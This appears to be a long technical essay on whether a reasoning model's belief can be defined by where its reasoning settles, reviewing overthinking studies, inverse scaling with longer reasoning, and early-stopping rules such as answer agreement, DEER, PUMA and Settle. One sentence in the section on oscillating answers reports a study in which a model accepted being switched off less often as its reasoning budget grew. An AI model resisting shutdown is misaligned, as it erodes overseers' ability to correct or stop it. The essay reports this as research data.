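Where a credence settles can also depend on what kind of further reasoning the model does. Mei and colleagues describe a model that said, with 75% confidence, that Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year was 1969. When a model then examined the reasoning specifically for flaws, it put the confidence in 1961 at 20%. Across their tests, critical prompts of this kind improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A credence might therefore stay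 the same through any amount of ordinary reasoning and still drop sharply when a model is asked to look for flaws, and the proposal doesn't specify which kind of reasoning should determine the belief.

A user can correct for a model's consistent overconfidence. If the answers it gives with 0.90 confidence are right 60% of the time, the user can read 0.90 as 0.60. This works best when the model still tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, because relabelling can't separate right and wrong answers that have the same confidence. But the corrected figure is the user's estimate of whether the answer is right. If the model bets as though its chance of being right were 0.90, then 0.90 still describes its belief better.

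## When further reasoning makes answers worse

A model that keeps reasoning can lose a right answer as well as grow too sure of a wrong one. Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning on after reaching a good answer, whether this makes the answer worse or only wastes effort. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced models to overthink. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM-8K test. Each time the model tried to end its reasoning, they replaced the end marker with "Wait" and let the model continue.

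| How the model reasoned | Average tokens | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| To its natural stop | 385 | 82.2% |
| With some added "Wait"s | 1,100 | 87.3% |
| With many added "Wait"s | 15,980 | 70.3% |
| Several fresh attempts, taking the most common answer | about 16,000 in all | about 92% |

By the end, the model had written about 40 times as much as it would have on its own. Ghosal and colleagues found the same rise and fall in two larger distilled models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and on harder math problems.

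They explain both the rise and the fall by variance, meaning how widely the model's answers spread. Picture the possible answers on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve whose centre is a distance d from the right answer, and an answer earns more the closer it lands. The average reward is then

exp(−d² / 2v) / √(2πv)

where v is the variance of the model's answers plus a fixed allowance for near misses. With d = 2, the reward is 0.054 when v is 1, 0.121 when v is 4 and 0.088 when v is 16. Some spread helps, because a few answers now land near the target, but with too much spread most of them miss by a long way. On this account each "Wait" just makes the answers more random, so Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion.

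I doubt this explains the early gain. Near misses get no credit on arithmetic problems, and a random number is rarely the exact answer. A gain of five points means about 67 more right answers out of 1,320, and it seems more likely that the model found some of its mistakes.

The explanation fits the later fall better. After each "Wait", the researchers sampled several answers from the same trace and measured their entropy. On GSM-8K, it rose from 0.23 at the natural stop to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens, so the model's answers were becoming more varied. But the measure probably also reflects differences in wording. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, entropy reached 3.0 while 78.3% of the answers were still right. If that entropy came only from differences in the final answers, the wrong ones would have to be spread over more than a thousand alternatives per question.

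### Tasks where longer reasoning hurts

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., July 2025) presents a set of tasks on which leading models of the time often did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always two. In another, it must predict a student's grade from facts such as hours of study and sleep. In a third, it must solve logic puzzles by working out who has which property from many clues.

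The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. To impose a length, they named a token budget in the prompt or used the model's effort setting. To study natural length, they mentioned no budget, collected five replies to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer.

| Task and model | Imposed length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
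| Fruit with probabilities, Claude Opus 4 | fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | fell similarly |
| Fruit with probabilities, o3 | stable | fell slightly |
| Fruit with probabilities, DeepSeek-R1 | stable | fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Fruit with code, Claude Opus 4 | fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | fell less |
| Fruit with code, o3 | rose | mixed |
| Logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | rose overall, with a dip | fell |
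| Logic puzzles, o3 | no clear trend | fell |

So the same model could do better on the same puzzles when asked to reason more, but worse in the replies where it happened to reason longer. Gema and colleagues found no decline on ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM-8K. This doesn't contradict the "Wait" experiment, which used much weaker models and made them reason much further past the point where they would have stopped.

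The results for natural length also can't show that extra reasoning caused the errors. An early mistake may instead cause the extra length, if it leads to contradictions that the model writes more to resolve. In the longest traces on the logic puzzles, the model tested one hypothesis after another and doubted deductions it had already made, which fits this explanation.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a similar difference between natural and imposed length in the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. They sampled at least 30 replies to each graduate-level science question and divided them into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors varied more in the longer half. Larger imposed reasoning budgets made the errors somewhat less varied.

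### Counting the answers that models lose

Researchers have to follow a single trace over time to find out what further reasoning does to a right answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every step of a trace and noted the earliest right one. They called the reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the trace still ended with the right answer, and harmful overthinking if it ended with a wrong one. Qwen3 ended with the right answer on 58.3% of the 2025 AIME problems, but at least one of its forced answers was right on 91.7%. The difference, about a third of all the problems, is harmful overthinking.

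This method can count lucky guesses as lost knowledge. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options and we force ten independent answers. At least one will be right 94% of the time, and about 69% of the time the model will be right at some point but wrong at the end. It would appear to overthink often, even though it never knew the answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on open questions than on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11% of solved questions), whereas guessing would produce the reverse. That is a fair reply to the objection about pure guessing, but it doesn't rule out a model that is considering three or four candidate answers and gives each of them at some point.

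Picking each trace's best point afterwards overstates the harm from further reasoning, even with many answers sampled per point. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) took 92,448 traces from six open models and forced 16 answers at each point, about every 256 tokens. Accuracy at the end averaged 9.03 percentage points below each trace's best point. But if a trace's true accuracy were 50% at all of 20 points, the best of the 20 measurements would still be about 73%, so some of the 9.03-point gap must be noise. The gap was 1.83 points on MATH-500 and 16.98 on the science questions of GPQA, where the models were less sure of their answers and the measurements were therefore noisier.

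In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) avoided the problem by choosing their starting points without looking at how the traces ended. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the "Wait" experiment. In each MATH-500 trace where a forced answer was right within the first 2,048 tokens, they went back to the earliest such point and let the model continue four times, up to a total of 4,096 tokens. The continuations from these 379 points were right 96.4% of the time on average, and at 348 of the points all four kept the right answer.

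The losses were also concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only about half the time, compared with 98% at the other points. This model therefore rarely lost a right answer through further natural reasoning, except on a handful of problems where its right answers were unstable all along.

Many graphs of overthinking show something else. They plot accuracy against length for whichever traces are still running, and easy problems tend to finish first. Imagine four traces, three right and one wrong. If two of the right ones finish, accuracy among the remaining traces drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin separated this effect from real changes in the answers between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens:

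| Distilled model | Change in accuracy among running traces | Due to changed answers | Due to traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | −8.3 points | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| 7 billion parameters | −4.4 points | +20.0 | −24.4 |

The traces that continued became more accurate, even though accuracy among the traces still running at each point fell. The researchers found the same pattern in three other small models. In a fourth, accuracy among the traces still running also rose. With budgets of up to 16,384 tokens, the estimated gain was 7.9 points, but the estimate was uncertain enough that a small loss remained possible.

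The same effect probably explains an alarming figure from Caldarella's team. After a trace first reached a right answer, the chance that it was still right fell to about 0.2 after some 100 further steps. Since their traces averaged about 17 steps, very few can have lasted that long, and those few were probably on the hardest problems. Difficulty may also explain why *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily with length in 960 traces by Nemotron-4B, since the traces came from 30 problems of varying difficulty. However, wrong traces contained more unproductive self-doubt than right ones of similar length, which is better evidence that the reasoning itself was going wrong.

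None of this explains the result of the "Wait" experiment, where accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.3%. That experiment averaged over every problem at every length, so no trace could drop out, and the fall came from fewer right answers.

### Models from 2026

For more recent models, the evidence comes mostly from effort settings, which let a user ask for more or less reasoning. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but every model failed some command-line tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort, it failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed, ending with 73 of 89.

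Those numbers can't show that extra effort did harm. Each model tried each of these tasks only once per setting, and 13 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as eight to five more than half the time. In a separate test by Sun and colleagues with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. Repeated attempts don't fully remove the problem. On GPQA, Inkling failed all four attempts at medium effort on five questions it had solved at least once at low effort. But a question that a model gets right a quarter of the time at either setting would show this pattern about one time in five.

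Other results from 2026 show a plateau more often than a decline:

- On a test of working out what context-dependent words refer to, *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports a rise in GPT-5.2's score from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at the highest effort. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each lost accuracy at one step up in effort, but for Opus and Gemini 3 Pro the scores at all settings lay within 0.03 of each other.
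- In the forecasting test *FutureSim* (2026), more effort made GPT-5.5's probabilities more accurate until the gains levelled off at high effort.
- On the visual puzzles of *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 improved from 2.4% to 10.6% across its range, while spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no gain.

Sun and colleagues cite one broad result in the other direction, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Still, the steep declines come from small models made to reason far past the point where they would naturally stop, or from 2025 models on tasks designed to mislead them, so I wouldn't assume that current models show the same declines.

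### Which further reasoning counts?

These experiments continue a model's reasoning in different ways and get different results. On MATH-500, repeatedly adding "Wait" lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.2% to 78.3%, but its answers improved when it continued its unfinished reasoning traces naturally. On GSM-8K, it got 70% right after 16,000 tokens of "Wait"s and about 92% right when it used 16,000 tokens for fresh attempts. Anyone who defines a model's belief as where its reasoning stops changing therefore has to specify how the reasoning is continued.

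Natural continuation interferes least with the model, but it adds reasoning only if a token limit cut the model off before it would have stopped on its own. If only natural continuation counts, the proposal mostly amounts to defining a model's belief as whatever it ends up answering.

Adding "Wait" extends the reasoning, but it also suggests that the answer is wrong, because the word appears in the trace as though the model had found a reason for doubt. After the tenth "Wait", a model that relies on its own earlier text has a lot of apparent evidence against its answer. A changed answer may therefore be partly a reaction to the prompting, as when someone repeatedly asks a model the same question.

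Zhou, Rong and Lin tested a stronger version of this. At 90 points where the model had a right answer, they inserted a sentence beginning with "Wait" into its reasoning, which admitted an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32.2% of the time and usually repeated the false answer. When allowed to continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the insertion (94.4%). The model's own further reasoning removed the planted mistake, which supports the proposal. Treating the forced answer as the belief would imply that the model changed its mind twice, when it may only have been repeating the last thing in the trace.

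Raising the effort setting can change what the model does as well as how long it thinks. In the original version of a programming test, the project's history contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. The proposal concerns reasoning without new information, so it doesn't cover answers that change because the model looked up the fix.

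Each fresh attempt starts a new trace rather than continuing an existing one. The success of fresh attempts gives some support to the averaged version of the proposal, which also pools many traces, although it averages credences instead of taking the most common answer.

A fall in accuracy doesn't refute the proposal, whichever procedure it names, because the proposal defines what a model believes and doesn't advise the model to keep reasoning. But one reason for the definition was that a model's first reply can miss what it can work out, and after enough "Wait"s the last reply can miss it too. A model that solves a sum in 385 tokens but gets it wrong after 16,000 has shown that it can do the sum, so its final answer is a poor guide to its best judgment.

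### Oscillating, drifting or settling on something false

An accuracy curve can't show whether a model that has reasoned for too long has settled on anything. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right each time its answers are checked. Its answers may have stopped changing, with the same 30 wrong every time. Or it may draw each answer afresh with a 70% chance of being right. Then about 21 right answers turn wrong between one check and the next, about 21 wrong ones turn right, and no question has a settled answer. On the steady-credence version of the definition, the model could still have a settled credence of 0.70.

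Counting flips in both directions would distinguish these cases. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, run to 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems. The paper reports that after 12,000 tokens, right answers turned wrong 79 times and wrong answers turned right 24 times. That is a net loss of 55 right answers, but the model had only about 33 at 12,000 tokens, and its reported accuracy fell by 0.9 points after that. The counts can't be correct as they stand, so they don't show whether the answers were oscillating.

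In natural traces, most answers seem to settle. After Datta and colleagues smoothed out brief flips, the answers that changed at all usually changed only a few times, with long stretches in between. Guan and colleagues found that most late steps did not change accuracy. Among those that did, losses became more common relative to gains, and in some stretches outnumbered them.

In the "Wait" experiment, entropy rose as the model reasoned past its natural stop, which suggests that its answers scattered more than they converged on a false one. The drift was steadier in the grade-prediction task. With no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which did predict grades. As its reasoning budget grew, it relied more on sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely prevented this, so the drift seems to come from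 reasoning with nothing to check against.

No published study seems to have tracked whether individual answers oscillate, drift or settle when a model is made to continue reasoning many times. A simple experiment could test this by repeating the "Wait" procedure, recording several forced answers to each question after every "Wait", and counting how often the most common answer changes.

The gap matters most when there is no right answer to compare with. Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether it minded being switched off. As they raised its reasoning budget, the share of replies that accepted this fell from 60% to 47%. We don't know whether a larger budget would have lowered the share further, raised it again or left it unchanged, so we can't say which figure, if either, is close to where the share would settle.

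## Why a repeated answer need not be a final one

The obvious way to check partway through a trace whether a model's answer has settled is to force an answer at intervals and see whether it stays the same. Developers care whether this works because stopping once the answer has settled would save money on tokens. For the settled-point proposal, the method tests whether the point where reasoning stops changing can be recognised during the trace.

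Liu and Wang (2025) present the hopeful case in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*. They forced an answer after every sentence of a trace and recorded what share of the trace the model had written when its answer stopped changing. This share is the answer convergence ratio, so an answer that settles at the seventh of ten sentences has a ratio of 0.7. The ratio gives the settled point of the fixed-answer version as a share of the trace.

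The ratio was often small on easy questions. For a distilled R1 model with 32 billion parameters, it was usually close to 0 on NaturalQuestions, whose factual questions need little reasoning. It peaked around 0.8 on GSM-8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on GPQA and AIME problems. So some reasoning often remained after the answer settled, but not much on hard questions.

Liu and Wang then turned the idea into a rule that ends the reasoning once ten forced answers in a row agree. These are the results for the same model:

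| Questions | Right with full reasoning | Right with the rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
| GSM-8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 14.1% | 76% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

On factual questions, the rule sometimes kept a correct answer that the model would later have changed. For example, when asked who voiced Nala in *The Lion King*, the model first answered Moira Kelly, which is correct, but switched to Julie Kavner as it kept reasoning. On MATH-500, though, the rule cut the average trace to a quarter of its length, at which point most answers would still have changed. Computing the convergence ratio requires a finished trace, whereas the rule uses only the answers so far.

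### Searching for a rule that works

The rule might work better with more than ten answers, or with answers spaced further apart. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested whether any version of the rule works. They had Qwen3-8B and a distilled R1 model with seven billion parameters solve problems from MATH-500 and the American competitions AMC and AIME. They saved the finished traces and forced answers from copies of them, as often as every 64 tokens. This left the saved reasoning unchanged, so they could test every rule on the same traces.

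The rules differed in how many recent answers they looked at (from 1 to 30) and what share of these had to agree (60%, 80% or all). They also differed in how often they forced an answer, how long they waited before they could stop, and whether they ignored hesitant or malformed answers. Together these choices gave 3,520 rules. Mo and colleagues preregistered them, which here means that they fixed the rules and the standards in their own files before running the evaluation. The standards were three gates:

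| Gate | Largest loss of accuracy | Smallest saving of tokens | Share of settings that must show a saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 80% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 70% |

There were 18 settings, each a different combination of model, test and random seed. The savings take into account the tokens spent on forced answers.

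None of the 3,520 rules passed any gate on the development problems, the set reserved for choosing a rule. Only 40 rules kept the loss of accuracy within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of tokens. Saving 10% of tokens lowered accuracy by at least 2.7 points, and saving 30% lowered it by at least 11.8.

The failure was narrower than these figures suggest. Each setting counted equally, although the AIME settings had only six development problems each. One extra wrong answer in an AIME setting lowers the overall average by 0.93 points, nearly the full drop that the conservative gate allows. When Mo and colleagues weighted every problem equally, 634 rules stayed within one point, and the best saved 9.13%, just short of the required 10%. On the training problems, 478 rules passed the conservative gate, and 364 of those also passed it on the test problems. So some rules worked on two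 of the three sets, but nobody could have identified them from the development set, which was meant for choosing a rule. The small sets can't fully explain the failure, because a rule based on confidence passed all three gates on the same problems.

### Placeholders

Mo and colleagues searched 1,500 traces by the distilled model on MATH-500 for the first time that three forced answers in a row agreed without a hesitant word such as "wait". This happened in 1,477 traces, and the shared answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the model finished its reasoning. In nearly half of the 1,500 traces, the model at some point gave the same answer three times and later abandoned it.

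In one trace the model gave the answer 37 and repeated it until it had appeared ten times in a row. A rule that needed three agreeing answers would have stopped the model after 256 tokens, but it went on to reach the correct answer, 46. In another trace, the model had to find a cosine and answered 0 to the first 27 requests, which spanned nearly half of the trace, before it worked out the correct value, −24/25. A third trace began with the question "What fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches?" For more than two thirds of that trace the forced answer was "D", although the question had no multiple-choice options. The correct answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last reading.

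The model had to put something in the answer box and wrote "D", which often goes there but can't be an opinion about a fraction. The 0 and the 37 look more sensible, but the model may have produced them in much the same way.

If the model already held an early answer, the wording of the request shouldn't matter much. Mo and colleagues tested this by cutting traces at the same points and asking for the answer in two ways. The two requests got different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither wording got correct answers much more often than the other, so the early disagreement wasn't caused by one bad prompt.

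Mo and colleagues conclude that early forced answers mostly result from the model being asked for one. That seems right for many of them, but a model with a weak opinion would also fail this test. Suppose it gives 37 a probability of 0.20 and 40 a probability of 0.19. A small change in wording could reverse their order while barely changing the model's credences. The forced answer wouldn't show how small the change was, because it contains only the leading candidate.

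The fall from 54% to 16% is a partial answer to Keeling and Street's objection that a model's credence depends on the wording of the question. But even at the end of the trace, the two requests got different answers about 13% of the time, so the settled point can depend on how one asks.

Two people also hand-labelled 134 cases in which a rule had stopped on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on the wrong answer in 33 cases and hadn't settled on anything in 76. The other 25 were formatting accidents like the "D". The 134 cases came from rules that needed only a few agreeing answers, the kind most likely to stop on a placeholder.

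### Asking for more agreement

Longer runs of agreement screen out many placeholders. In this comparison, the rules read an answer every 128 tokens and stopped only when all the recent ones agreed:

| Agreeing answers required | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 92% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 76% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 60% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
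| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

At twelve answers, the rule stopped 2,045 traces, 216 of them on an answer the model later abandoned. Without the stop, the model would have corrected a mistake in 155 of those 216 traces, replaced one wrong answer with another in 45, and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 16.

Much of the 155 to 16 ratio follows from how often finished traces are right, so the ratio does not by itself show that late changes are nearly always improvements. If a trace ends with the right answer, any different answer it gave earlier must have been wrong. Mo and colleagues accept this and base their argument on the 155 lost corrections, which are about 8% of all stops.

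They also say that reaching agreement is no evidence that the reasoning has finished. Their table suggests that it is some evidence, since the share of abandoned answers falls from 60% to 7% as the rule requires more agreement. Part of that fall may come from delay alone, because a stricter rule stops later, when less reasoning is left to change the answer. The floor near 7% may have a similar cause, since only long traces can produce 24 readings at this spacing, and long traces tend to come from hard problems.

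### One trace or several

Agreement is much better evidence when it comes from separate traces. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Three independent traces all reach the right answer with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and all reach the wrong one with probability 0.4³, or 0.064. So if all three agree, their answer is right with probability 0.216 / 0.280, or 77%. If twelve agree, the probability is over 99%.

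If the answer in a trace is already fixed before the first of three readings, all three will agree, but the shared answer will still be right only 60% of the time. Real traces fall between this case and fully independent readings. Each new stretch of reasoning is a chance to find an error, but consecutive readings share nearly all of their text, so an early mistake can affect every one of them.

Mo and colleagues didn't vary the degree of independence experimentally, so this part of their explanation rests on argument. Independence also wouldn't be enough by itself. Voting across traces works because each trace has had the chance to finish. If the model's habitual first guess at a problem is 37, ten separate traces might all give 37 when cut off after 256 tokens.

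The two kinds of agreement are also relevant to different tests of the proposal. Agreement between finished traces supports sameness across runs, while agreement between readings within a trace shows only that the answer has lasted so far. In the 391 example, the five identical answers before the factorization were agreement within a trace.

### Reading confidence at a pause

The method that passed all three gates is DEER, short for Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. It waits until the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction, and forces a trial answer there. Its confidence is the average probability of the answer's tokens:

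C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If the confidence C is above a threshold, the model stops reasoning and answers. Otherwise, DEER discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning. A placeholder can repeat indefinitely without ever becoming probable, which may be why checking confidence catches cases that checking agreement misses. Yang and colleagues found that confidence in trial answers tended to be clearly lower when the reasoning was incomplete or flawed.

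With a threshold of 0.995, DEER lost 0.33 points of accuracy in the test by Mo and colleagues and saved 28.2% of tokens. It also passed on two models that had played no part in choosing the threshold. To find out why it did better, Mo and colleagues changed what the rules read and where they read it, one at a time:

| What the rule reads | Where | Best saving for a loss of at most one point | Gates passed |
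|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | regular intervals | 0.2% | 0 |
| Agreement | pauses in the reasoning | 3.9% | 0 |
| Confidence | regular intervals | 13.9% | 0 |
| Confidence | pauses in the reasoning | 28.3% | 3 |

Confidence at regular intervals saved tokens in 14 of the 18 settings, one short of the 15 needed to meet the conservative gate's 80% requirement.

The threshold has to be very high. At 0.95, DEER's loss rose to 5.9 points. This helps explain a much worse result from Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*. They took finished traces from five models, forced an answer after each step, and found the first point where confidence passed 0.95. The answer at that point was wrong 44% of the time. At the first point where three answers agreed, it was wrong 64% of the time. The models later corrected 42% of the wrong answers chosen by confidence and 55% of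 those chosen by agreement. Min and colleagues found no threshold that was both safe and efficient, but they tried none above 0.97, and their tests included olympiad and graduate-level science questions.

According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires these models to end their reasoning on their own after giving a trial answer. On MATH-500, this second condition alone led to higher accuracy than confidence alone.

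### Checking whether the reasoning repeats itself

Min and colleagues argue that a rule should depend on the reasoning as well as the answer. Their method, PUMA, uses a small model to turn each step into a vector and measures how similar that step is to the previous one. They trained this model on pairs of steps labelled as new or redundant, so that two steps on the same topic don't count as repetition if the second makes progress.

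When a step looks redundant, PUMA forces an answer and requires a confidence above 0.98. It then waits for the next redundant step and forces another. The model stops only if the answer is the same and its confidence hasn't dropped by more than 0.03. For long traces that repeat themselves, a fallback ends the reasoning after several redundant steps in a row if the model has given a fairly confident answer at some point.

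Across five models and five tests, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens and kept accuracy at about the level of full reasoning. Removing its parts one at a time from the version for the distilled 7B model had these effects:

| Version of PUMA | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Without the check for redundant steps | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Without the check that answers agree | 57.3% | 37.8% |
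| Without the confidence threshold | 53.7% | 55.3% |

Agreement therefore helps when a rule combines it with other signals. Mo and colleagues limit their negative result to agreement used alone, so the two studies are compatible.

Repetition isn't a certain sign that a model has finished reasoning either. Trying one divisor after another looks repetitive, but each attempt adds a fact, and the next could overturn the answer. A detector would have to recognise this. A model can also repeat itself because it is stuck. In most of the traces that the fallback ended, the model was wrong and would have stayed wrong with full reasoning.

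In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten early-stopping methods on five models and eight tests, and none was consistently best. The methods struggled most with coding and factual questions. Nguyen and colleagues also found signs that models sometimes keep reasoning in the reply after their reasoning is cut short. When that happens, the forced answer partly reflects reasoning done after the cut, so it isn't a reliable measure of the model's position at the cut.

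### Learning from hindsight

*SETTLE* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) uses finished traces to teach a model when to stop. It calls an answer stable under the same condition as the fixed-answer version. In one trace, Qwen3-4B calculated an angle in a pie chart as 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, changed to 106, and returned to 107 for good by 1,573 tokens. A rule based on the first correct answer would pick the earlier point, but the answer was stable only from the later one.

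By this standard, early settling is common. In 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's traces on MATH-500, a correct answer appeared before the end and never changed, typically after 21% of the trace. This is much earlier than the peak of 0.8 that Liu and Wang found on the same test. Length may explain part of the difference, since Qwen3-4B's traces averaged over 4,000 tokens and those of Liu and Wang's model averaged under 2,000. Brown and colleagues forced at most 40 answers per trace, so they may have missed some brief flips.

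The 87.8% measure can't be used as a stopping rule because it requires the correct answers and the rest of the trace. The training method, also called Settle, doesn't need the correct answers. It marks the points where the model's answer already matches all its later ones, right or wrong, and trains the model to end its reasoning there and to continue at earlier points. The trained model then stops without any forced answers. On MATH-500, it used 40% fewer tokens and lost half a point of accuracy. On GPQA, it used 13% fewer tokens, and on Minerva, another set of quantitative problems, its accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

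The most useful result for the proposal comes from Brown and colleagues, who tested whether a model's probability of stopping predicts that its answer will last. They took points in the original model's traces where its answer was correct, and paired points at the same token count so that one answer would stay correct to the end and the other wouldn't. The trained model was more likely to stop at the point with the lasting answer in about 70% of pairs. The original model did so in 50%, no better than chance. So a partial trace contains some information about whether its answer will last, and a model can learn to use it, but 70% is too low to reliably identify a given answer as final.

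### Hard to detect, but possibly there

These experiments show that a settled point is hard to recognise before a trace ends, but they don't rule out that one exists. Mo and colleagues can call a stop premature only because the model later settled on a different answer. In some of their traces, that final answer was very steady. On one problem whose correct answer was 116, the model first repeated 52 and then gave 154 in each of the last 62 readings. Under the fixed-answer version, 154 would be the model's belief, though a false one, and a rule that stopped at 52 would have misidentified it.

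To argue that no settled answer exists, one would need traces in which the answer keeps changing however long the model reasons. None of these experiments looked for that, because their traces ended at the model's natural stop or at a token limit. Mo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stop raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. Some of the answers it gave at that stop therefore weren't settled. But they may have settled later, as the guesses about a halting program do, without anything in the record to show it.

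The difficulty matters less for honesty tests than for saving tokens. A tester can usually let the model finish, so they don't need to guess from the first three answers whether it will end at 37 or 46. If the tester has to stop early, some stopping rules limit how many right answers are lost. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compares several rules set to the same tolerance for such losses.

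## Stopping rules with statistical guarantees

The halting argument shows that no stopping rule can both always give a signal and never be wrong, but a rule with a known error rate is still possible. DEER and the agreement rules have no known error rate. Their users choose a threshold by trial and error and can't say how often it will fail on new questions. A more principled rule could weigh the expected benefit of further reasoning against the computation it takes, limit how often it stops wrongly, or estimate how much the answer could still change.

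### When more thought isn't worth its cost

According to Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, the economic approach dates from 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good separately proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, developed the idea into a general theory. If we look only one step ahead, a step of reasoning is worth taking when

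E[best expected utility after the step] − best expected utility now > cost of the step

where E averages over the possible results of the step. Each "best expected utility" is that of the action that looks best at the time. The left side minus the cost is the value of the computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full version, which also counts the gains and costs of the reasoning that could follow. The reasoner stops when no computation has a positive value.

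Suppose the model in the 391 example has tried 13 as a divisor and has a credence of 0.86 that 391 is prime. One more cent of computation would settle the question. If a right answer is worth V and a wrong one nothing, the expected value is 0.86V for answering now and V for answering after the check. The check therefore gains 0.14V, and it is worth running if that is more than one cent. More generally, the model should stop once its credence in its answer exceeds 1 − (1 cent / V).

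| Value of a right answer | Expected gain from the check | At a credence of 0.86 | Credence needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.7 cents | stop | 0.80 |
| 10 cents | 1.4 cents | continue | 0.90 |
| $10 | $1.40 | continue | 0.999 |

The same model with the same evidence would therefore stop at different credences for different decisions. In the five-cent case, it would answer "prime" when spending one more cent would have shown that it was wrong. Stopping there is a sensible way to spend money, but it doesn't show that the model's credence has settled. If this stopping point defined belief, the model could believe that 391 is prime when answering a pub quiz but have no belief about it yet when choosing an encryption key.

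If a credence of 0.86 is well calibrated, the check has an 86% chance of raising it to 1 and a 14% chance of lowering it to 0, so the expected credence after the check is still 0.86. The check can still be worth running because it lets the choice of answer depend on the result.

A rule that looks only one step ahead tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one step. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between two options. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the two rates are equally likely. The reasoner can simulate the second option as often as it likes, but each simulation slightly reduces its total reward. After one simulated success, the second option is ahead, with an expected success rate of 5/9. One failure would only bring it back level with the first, so a single further simulation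 has no value and the one-step rule stops. But two failures would reverse the choice, so continuing is worthwhile if each simulation reduces the reward by less than 0.8% of the value of a success.

Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy's average number of steps is at most the value of knowing the truth divided by the cost per step. For the ten-dollar question, with steps at one cent each, this limit is $1.40 / $0.01, or 140 steps. Even under this policy, a particular run may have no limit. In the example with two options, successes and failures can keep cancelling out.

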